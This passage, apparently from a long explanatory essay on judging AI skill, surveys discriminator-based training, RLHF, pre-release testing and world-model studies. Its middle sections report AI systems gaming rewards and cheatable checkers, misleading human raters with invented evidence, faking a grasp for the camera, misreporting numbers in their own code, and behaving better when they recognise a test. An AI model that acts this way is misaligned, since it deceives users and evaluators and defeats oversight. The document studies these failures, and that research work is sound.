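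Hong and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring 3,120 solutions to AIME problems, with the open model Qwen3-30B as both teacher and judge. Scoring by the explicit criteria ranked a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. Scoring by how likely the teacher would have been to write each solution did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The 35% figure may exaggerate the problem, because more than half of the solutions came from students trained to produce text to which the teacher assigned high probability. It still shows that a solution can closely resemble the teacher's work and be wrong.

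### A critic that reasons about pairs

Discriminators can teach mathematics when they can check it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models using only expert answers and a discriminator, which they call a critic. Their method, RARO, does not use a verifier, a program that determines whether an answer is correct. The same language model serves as both student and critic.

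The critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the student, and reasons step by step before deciding which is the expert's or declaring a tie. In the mathematical tasks, a correct choice earns the critic 1 point and a tie earns it 0.55, so it should choose only when it is more than 55% sure. The student earns 1 point if the critic mistakes the student's answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

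Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, a trained model tried 19 wrong combinations before finding 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)). Solutions take a search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. Cai and colleagues also tested RARO on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems whose answers are often as hard to check as to find.

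| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Copying expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| With a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% |

On DeepMath, RARO scored 8.2 points higher than the best other method without a verifier, which scored 49.3%. Both results are good evidence of skill, because a program checked the final scores and the critic had no part in them.

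RARO came closest to matching a verifier on Countdown, where answers were easiest to check. It achieved 94% of the verifier's improvement there, compared with 55% for a model of the same size on DeepMath. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that ease of checking caused the gap, but we would expect such a gap if the critic was really checking the answers.

Further experiments on DeepMath with the smaller model support this. The model normally scored 41.3% after training with RARO. Without step-by-step reasoning, the critic came to rate every comparison a tie, and the model scored 35.9%, about the same as from copying expert answers (35.7%). When the critic judged each answer without the expert's beside it, the model scored 36.9%.

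The critic also had little style to judge, because it saw only the answers and not the student's reasoning, and the expert examples for DeepMath were bare final answers, such as the equation of a line. Seeing the expert's answer also made the critic's task easier, much as an answer key would, although the critic wasn't told which answer was the expert's. If the two answers agree, it can safely declare a tie, and if they differ, it only has to work out which is right.

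The student still exploited the critic. When the critic trained only on recent answers, the student cycled through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them, and the score fell to 35.4%. RARO avoids this by mixing answers from all earlier stages into the critic's training, much as Ma and colleagues did for chat.

### Expert solutions with errors in them

RARO's critic had little stylistic information to use, but a discriminator that reads whole solutions has much more. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that labelling every expert solution good and every student solution bad lets the discriminator succeed by recognising who wrote the text. It then gives low scores even to the student's correct solutions.

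Their method, R-AIRL, changes the labels in two ways. It labels a student's solution good if the final answer matches the expert's. It also gives the discriminator expert solutions with deliberate errors, labelled bad. For school arithmetic, a program changes a plus sign to a minus, alters a number or swaps the final answer with an earlier figure. For medical and scientific questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. These solutions keep much of the expert's style, so the discriminator can no longer identify the right label from style alone.

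Fanconi and colleagues tested each change on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. With the plain labels, a student with 3 billion parameters solved 31% of them. Counting its correct answers as good raised this to 56%. Adding the inserted errors kept accuracy between 56% and 58% but improved the discriminator. The correlation between the discriminator's scores and correctness was 0.18 with the plain labels, 0.47 after the first change and 0.54 after both. The correlation between its scores and the solution's format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The better discriminator was also more useful for choosing among several solutions by the same student.

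The biggest gain therefore came from comparing the student's final answers with the expert's. For arithmetic problems with a single correct answer, this is very close to what a verifier does. Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, which is true in the sense that it needs no information beyond the expert's solutions.

R-AIRL did better than copying the expert solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. Its largest gains were in arithmetic, where one model scored 85.8%, compared with 70.1% with copying and 89.0% with a verifier. Both exceptions involved Llama 3.1, which scored lower with R-AIRL than with copying on a broad science exam (43.3% against 47.2%) and on medical questions (77.6% against 79.5%). R-AIRL made no real difference on AIME problems, where every version scored below 5%.

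These figures use whichever version of R-AIRL worked best for each model and subject. The most reliable version judges only the complete solution. In another version, the discriminator scores every token, which should show more precisely where the student went wrong. With this version, the model that had reached 85.8% in arithmetic scored 38.4%, perhaps because the discriminator makes more mistakes when it has to judge so many small pieces.

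Scoring every token helped to locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operation in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the discriminator's score. For the best model, the drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The errors resembled those in the discriminator's training data, so it might do less well with mistakes that students make on their own.

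Fanconi and colleagues also warn against judging the training by the discriminator's accuracy alone. That accuracy should fall towards 50% when training succeeds, but in some of their runs it fell while the student solved no more problems than before. They treat the fall as a good sign only when the student's accuracy on new problems also rises.

### What the discriminator has to check

A student can learn a skill from a discriminator that can distinguish skilled from unskilled work in the same style. GAD's discriminator probably couldn't do this for competition mathematics. RARO's critic could do it for Countdown by checking the arithmetic, and R-AIRL's discriminator learned to do it for school problems from examples that separated errors from style.

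Computer programs are a harder case, because a program can look right and fail when someone runs it. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using 22,000 repairs by human programmers as examples. People usually change as little as possible when they fix a bug. A model trained only against a discriminator learned to make similarly small changes, but its repairs were no more likely to work. Damani and colleagues conclude that a repair's style is easier to imitate than its correctness, because anyone can see how small a change is but not whether it works.

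They then rewarded the model only for repairs that passed a set of tests, and used the discriminator to set the size of the reward. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes small. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model also produced accurate programs, but it rewrote the code from scratch despite instructions not to. The discriminator was useful for assessing whether a repair looked human, though it was poor at detecting whether the program worked.

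Such a discriminator can also improve correctness when the tests are faulty. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues deliberately gave the model number puzzles with a checker that it could cheat. Training on the checker alone taught the model to cheat. With the discriminator added, the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating solutions don't look like human ones, so the discriminator could recognise them by their style without checking whether they were correct.

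Some tasks, such as writing poems, have no separate test of correctness. Cai and colleagues also used RARO to train a model to write poems, with about 40,000 published poems as the expert examples. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one 25% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained only to imitate the examples. This shows that the model learned more than how to fool the critic it was trained against, but GPT-5 is also a language model and may have some of the same preferences as the critic. If the target skill is writing poems that people enjoy, the obvious follow-up test is to show the model's poems to human readers.

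## Systems trained to satisfy human judges

Developers often train systems on human ratings, so the rater acts as a discriminator. Machine discriminators tend to reward style when they can't check correctness, and people can do the same. Raters also have less freedom than the judges in conversation tests, who could ask whatever they liked. A rater usually sees an answer or a pair of video clips and has a few minutes to decide.

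### A hand in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) showed how to train systems on tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. People compare short clips of the system's behaviour, so nobody has to write down what makes a good backflip. The clips can cover less than 1% of what the system does in training.

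The system starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program looks for the scoring rule, called a reward function, that best explains the person's choices so far, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn a higher score. As the system improves, the program selects the pairs of clips whose ranking is least certain, the person judges them, and the program revises the reward function.

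The usual way to fit a reward function to such choices assumes that

P(person prefers clip A) = σ(total reward of A − total reward of B)

where σ works as it did for GAD's discriminator. If people choose each clip equally often, the two must have the same score.

A system trained on human ratings gets the same reward for appearing to do a task as for doing it, if the rater can't see the difference. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. On a flat screen, hiding an object behind a hand can look much like holding it. Covering the object is also easier than closing the fingers around it, so the robot could get the reward without learning the harder skill.

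The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth, but they did not change the training method. The lines dealt with this shortcut, but raters would still have missed any fault that the lines did not reveal. A second camera at the side would have been a good follow-up test, because a real grasp looks like a grasp from any angle.

The same method worked well when the video showed everything that mattered. The system learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. When OpenAI's researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant. It is hard to appear to do a backflip without doing one, so the raters' approval was strong evidence of the skill.

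### Answers that convinced the raters

Developers of language models later adopted this approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An answer to a difficult question is more like the grasp than the backflip, because it can look right to a reader and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured whether such training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

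In the question-answering task, a model received two possible answers to a question about a long story, chose one and argued for it. The raters were 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering. They saw the story, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, so few raters could have read one in full in that time.

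In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues determined whether the program was actually correct using tests that people had designed without a time limit, an average of 34 per problem.

People are too slow to rate every answer during training, so RLHF uses an automatic stand-in for them. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two stand-ins. One was trained on earlier human ratings of arguments about the same kind of story, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. This reward predicted the students'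 verdicts better than the full set of tests did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as one student's verdict predicted another's (0.63).

Raters then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and stand-in | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
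| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 and 18 percentage points, the figures usually quoted from this work, which is a relative increase of about 60%. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

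With the first stand-in, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of those errors may come from the scoring, which counted an unsure rater as rejecting the answer. But raters also became more confident about wrong answers. The trained models quoted selectively or invented evidence in their arguments, and their faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

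Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small model trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected when a model was writing flawed code that researchers had deliberately trained it to write. Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than chance on these models, so success at detecting deliberately trained deception was poor evidence that a probe could detect deception that developed unintentionally.

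### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that during training the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, and the model standing in for the human raters received none of it. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% as insufficient.

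A model trained this way usually cannot find the right answer, and its judge cannot recognise it, so training can only make the model's argument sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the trained model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

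They then repeated the training with general preferences, giving both the model and its judge the full stories. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Chandna and colleagues blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but one of their own experiments counts against this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer questions, but the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

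Wen and colleagues replied that the judge's ignorance was deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check a long article. They added that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people, and that popular training software often shortens texts. The first point is a reasonable defence of the judge, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model. Large developers have no reason to do that, and Wen and colleagues don't mention it in their paper. The critics are right that this was not a standard set-up.

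Still, the critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and nothing they found casts doubt on it. People with the story in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the training than before. The criticism also applies less to the programming result. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect. So the study is good evidence that approval can rise without correctness when convincing people is easier than being right, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training creates that situation.

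Neither side tested a model close to today's. Wen and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, so we can learn little from their percentages about how often current models mislead people. In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described skimming records in which an automatic grader had marked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported, and that the difference mattered. The case shows that a person reading a good explanation from a current model can still miss a problem that checking the code would reveal, but it is one person's experience and doesn't show that human ratings caused the false account.

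### When a model recognises a test

A judge may also see the system only during tests. Before releasing a model, AI companies give it opportunities to cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions, and examine what it does. They want to know how the model tends to behave, not what it can do, but the odds formula still applies. Here, a false pass occurs when a model behaves well in the test but badly elsewhere.

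Suppose that a badly behaved model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those, and that it passes the remaining tests with probability q. Then

false pass rate = r + (1 − r) × q

If q is 10% and the model recognises half the tests, the false pass rate is 55%. With the even prior odds and 95% pass rate of the earlier example, a pass would raise the probability of good behaviour to only 63%, compared with 90% if the model recognised none of the tests.

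Running more tests helps if the model recognises some and not others at random. A bad model with a 55% chance of passing each test would pass ten in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Extra tests help much less if they all share a telltale feature.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its guidelines for Claude models. A model may point out that it might be in a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

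Companies publish some of these measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In January 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of the system card that Igor Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, without substantial further experiments, the testers could learn little about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

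A model can also recognise a test without saying so. For a post on the Alignment Science blog, Anthropic's researchers chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being tested. They acknowledged that this selection was far from enough to rule out less obvious forms of awareness.

Anthropic now uses tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model recognises a test without saying so. An investigator applies the tools to each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity links the idea of being tested to a particular choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and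 32% for Opus 5.

These percentages depend on how well the tools and the judge work, so they may be too high or too low. They also can't replace r in the formula, because they count every choice that the idea of a test affected, whether it made the behaviour better, worse or just different. In cheema's view, the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so it is hard to know how far to discount the model's good results.

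In a small outside experiment, peralice gave models a scenario designed to tempt them into cheating, with or without an opening line saying that it was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The design resembles Pfungst's trials with informed and uninformed questioners in that only the cue changes.

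The experiment took a couple of days and covered one scenario, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line had the strongest effect of several that peralice tried on earlier models, so other wordings might matter less. There may also be an innocent explanation, since a model might take the line as a hint that the user cares how it gets the answer, and cheat less for that reason. Even then, an announced test would have suggested a cheating rate of 7% for a model that cheated about five times as often without the announcement.

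### A low risk, and the reasons for it

AI companies use test results to estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the alignment tests, because it thought the model might have weakened them by recognising that it was being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that more remained undetected.

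METR was more confident than it would have been from the tests alone, because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use is a good follow-up test because it is the behaviour people care about. It is less informative about rare situations that may not have arisen in those weeks, including those in which a model could do the most harm.

By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the new rating and explains that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The full argument is in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which includes as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

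In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the models' training and Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the evidence was far from ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring.

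The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

They think the risk is low because of what the models can't do, and the evidence for that comes largely from tests the models failed. A model that recognised a test and held back would look less capable than it was. Anthropic considers such hidden abilities unlikely but lists them among the report's limitations. Even if Anthropic is right, the argument from limited ability will weaken as models improve, and the case for low risk will then depend more on the behavioural tests that METR considers inadequate.

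## Models that predict well: city streets, orbits, board games and human choices

Anyone can check a model's predictions of a taxi's next turn or a planet's next position against the facts, so the model doesn't have to convince a judge. But people often value accurate predictions as a sign that the model has learned the structure behind the data, such as the street map or the law of gravity. Researchers call this internal knowledge a world model. A system that has one should also handle situations missing from its training. The best places to test for a world model are those where the true structure is already known.

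### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on directions for journeys across Manhattan. They took the start and end points from taxi records and worked out routes on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave the start, the destination and then a list of moves such as "north" or "east", but not the map.

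One model learned from the shortest routes. A second learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic, and a third learned from random wandering. All three chose a legal turn almost 100% of the time. On journeys outside its training data, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Checking whether moves are legal can be a very weak test, as Vafa and colleagues show with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two positions may differ in ways that matter only many moves later, so a test of the next move alone won't detect the difference.

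They therefore designed two measures that test longer sequences of moves. Suppose one driver goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any directions that work for one driver from there must work for the other. If the model allows "north, north" after the first route but not after the second, it has treated one corner as two. Suppose a third driver reaches a different corner, where going north twice is impossible. The model should allow "north, north" for the first driver and reject it for the third.

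For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues listed the shortest continuations that are possible after one route but not after the other. They did this once with the real map and once with the model's own probabilities, counting a step as allowed if the model gave it more than a 1% chance. Then

precision = differences the model makes that are real ÷ all differences the model makes

recall = real differences the model makes ÷ all real differences

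Two routes to the same place have no real differences, so the model scores 1 for such a pair if it treats them as equivalent and 0 if it distinguishes between them in any way.

| Training routes | Same place (precision) | Different places (precision) | Different places (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

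The low scores of the first two models may be partly unfair. They were trained only on efficient routes, which gave them little basis for assigning even a 1% probability to a legal but wasteful turn. The third model is a fairer test because its training included every kind of legal turn. It told different places apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

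Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the third model's directions for 6,400 journeys, using real streets wherever the directions allowed it. The map contained streets that supposedly ran north-west but pointed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors would not explain this, because a map drawn from correct directions with random errors inserted at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

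Another test forced the models to take detours. At each step, a random legal turn had some chance of replacing the model's choice, and the model had to continue from there. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys with no detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. Its training routes averaged about 40 moves, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour into about a third of journeys. The model failed on nearly that many, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make it fail.

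The model trained on random routes did far better. It still completed 97% of journeys when half of its turns were open to replacement, even though its map was impossible. The map was therefore good enough for finding a way round obstacles, but nobody could have used it to learn the layout of Manhattan. The large difference between the two models came from their training data, and the share of legal turns did not reflect this difference.

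Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the language models of the time. They gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats, and it solved every one in which the clues settled the answer. When two different sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on the measure of whether it did this.

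### Orbits without Newton's law

Astronomers could predict the planets well before they could explain their motion. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

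The researchers trained the model on 10 million simulated solar systems. In systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, starting with our own solar system and giving it the true force at 1% of the points. This should have been easy if the model had been using Newton's law, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

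In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of the answers and got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which says that the force does not depend on distance at all. Two of the other formulas also left distance out. The search itself was capable of finding the right law. When a very simple program predicted the forces directly from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's formula from all five samples.

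The model's errors are partly excusable because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and the planet's path reveals almost nothing about that mass. Heavy and light planets fall towards the sun at the same rate. But Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a model that had learned the inverse-square rule could have worked out the other forces.

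They also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, along with ten numbers that were the forces, though the prompt didn't say so, and had to fill in the missing numbers. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so this looks more like a failure of performance, in using a law they knew, than a failure of competence.

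### Why the orbit model failed

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the model's data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens carried no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

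They trained new transformers on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, adding small random errors so that the models learned to recover from their own mistakes. They varied how many past positions a model could use, then probed its internal activity for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse. The table shows how well a probe could recover each, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
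|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long record, the model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it calculated something very close to Newton's force. Basic mechanics explains why two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

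The acceleration is proportional to the force. A model given 100 past positions has an easier way to predict the next one than working out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues removed that shortcut by giving the model only the last two positions, from which it could hardly make an accurate prediction without working out the acceleration.

The models with longer records also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Anyone choosing between these models by accuracy alone would have picked the one further from Newton's law. That model had still learned something true, since planets do follow ellipses. But unlike Newton's law, an ellipse is no help in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

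This is a good explanation of why the original model failed, but it does not show that the new one learned all of Newton's law. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the model could not have learned how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the test in which the model had to learn to predict forces from a few examples.

### A board inside the network

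The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

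Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a list of symbols, one for each square played, with no indication that the symbols stood for squares or that there was a board. After training, the next move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. A store of memorised games, like Block's table of conversations, could not have achieved that error rate.

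To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% when applied to an untrained network, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out a weakness in that result. The probe was a small neural network, so it might have computed the board from traces of the moves instead of reading a board the model had already computed. This objection applies less to a linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, but the linear probes Li and colleagues tried were wrong about more than 20% of squares.

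Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on this distinction worked, whereas the earlier probes had failed because they were trained on colour. This is a reason not to conclude too much when a probe finds nothing, since the information may be present in a form that nobody has thought to look for.

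A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity slightly, just enough to make the probe report a different disc on one square, and let the network finish its calculation. If the model uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board.

They did match, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. Li and colleagues counted both the illegal moves that the model predicted and the legal ones that it missed as errors. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average was 0.06. The model can't have learned the right answers for those boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal board.

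Later work supports the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have found similar internal records of the position in models that play chess.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT does represent the board internally, but the way it works out the position may be untidy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, describes many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. When a player moves to A4 while the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards one particular owner. This is often right, and when it is wrong, later parts of the network usually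 correct it.

The model does something similar when it chooses a move. A move can be made legal by 1,036 patterns of discs. For about three quarters of these, the researchers found a single artificial neuron that almost perfectly detected either the pattern or a small group of patterns that included it. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is useful because the corners are rarely available early in a game.

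The researchers' best guess was that the model had no compact procedure for updating the board, only a large collection of such rules. That might explain why it still makes an occasional illegal move, which a short ordinary program for Othello never would. But readers of the report pointed out that a sound procedure can look like a jumble of local checks when a network carries out all its steps at once. The obvious way to follow a game is to update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A large set of local rules may be close to the best such a network can do.

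Vafa and colleagues, who ran the orbit study, also tested how far a model's knowledge of the Othello board carries over to new tasks. They randomly labelled Othello positions 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on 100 examples. A model that bases its answers on the board position should give the same answer for any two orders of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained transformer did worse than the untrained one at giving different answers for different positions, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

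The researchers suspected that the trained models grouped together positions with the same legal moves, since their training had rewarded nothing else. In one experiment they fine-tuned another type of network to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but even then the legal moves on its predicted board were frequently correct.

The paper's own figures also include better results for the transformer trained on Othello. It correctly said which colour had more discs on the board 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without Othello training. It also did better on two other questions about the position. Random labels are a strange thing to learn, and these questions seem closer to what people mean by using knowledge of the board. Othello-GPT's legal moves are therefore good evidence that it tracks the game, but weaker evidence that it will use the board when it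 learns a new task.

As in Manhattan, training data made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues applied their two measures to Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games, and to a version trained on about 110,000 championship games. Othello-GPT did well on both measures and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The championship model did badly on both and failed as soon as the moves became unusual. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games show far less of the rules.

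The Manhattan models also show that a probe can succeed even when a model's map is badly wrong. A linear probe on the random-route model identified the current intersection 99% of the time, yet that model's map was full of impossible streets. The probe tested only for the current position, and a map also includes where each street leads.

### Predicting people

Researchers who test a model of the human mind don't know the mind's true structure. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices from 160 experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted people's choices better than several rival models, and its developers saw it as a step towards a unified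 theory of human cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, find it unsurprising that Centaur's choices match human choices, because it was trained to match them. They argue that a good match can't show which mechanism a system uses, because many different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

Their main example is the two-step task, which Centaur's developers had also used. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other rocket's planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly. Some people repeat whichever choices led to treasure. Others plan ahead, and if they find treasure after a rocket flew to the planet it rarely visits, they switch to the other rocket. Centaur still predicted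 people's choices well when its developers replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave the task to five general-purpose language models that had no special training on human choices. They scored each model by the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. A model that gave both options a 50% chance every time would score 0.69.

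| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with notes on the task | 0.54 |
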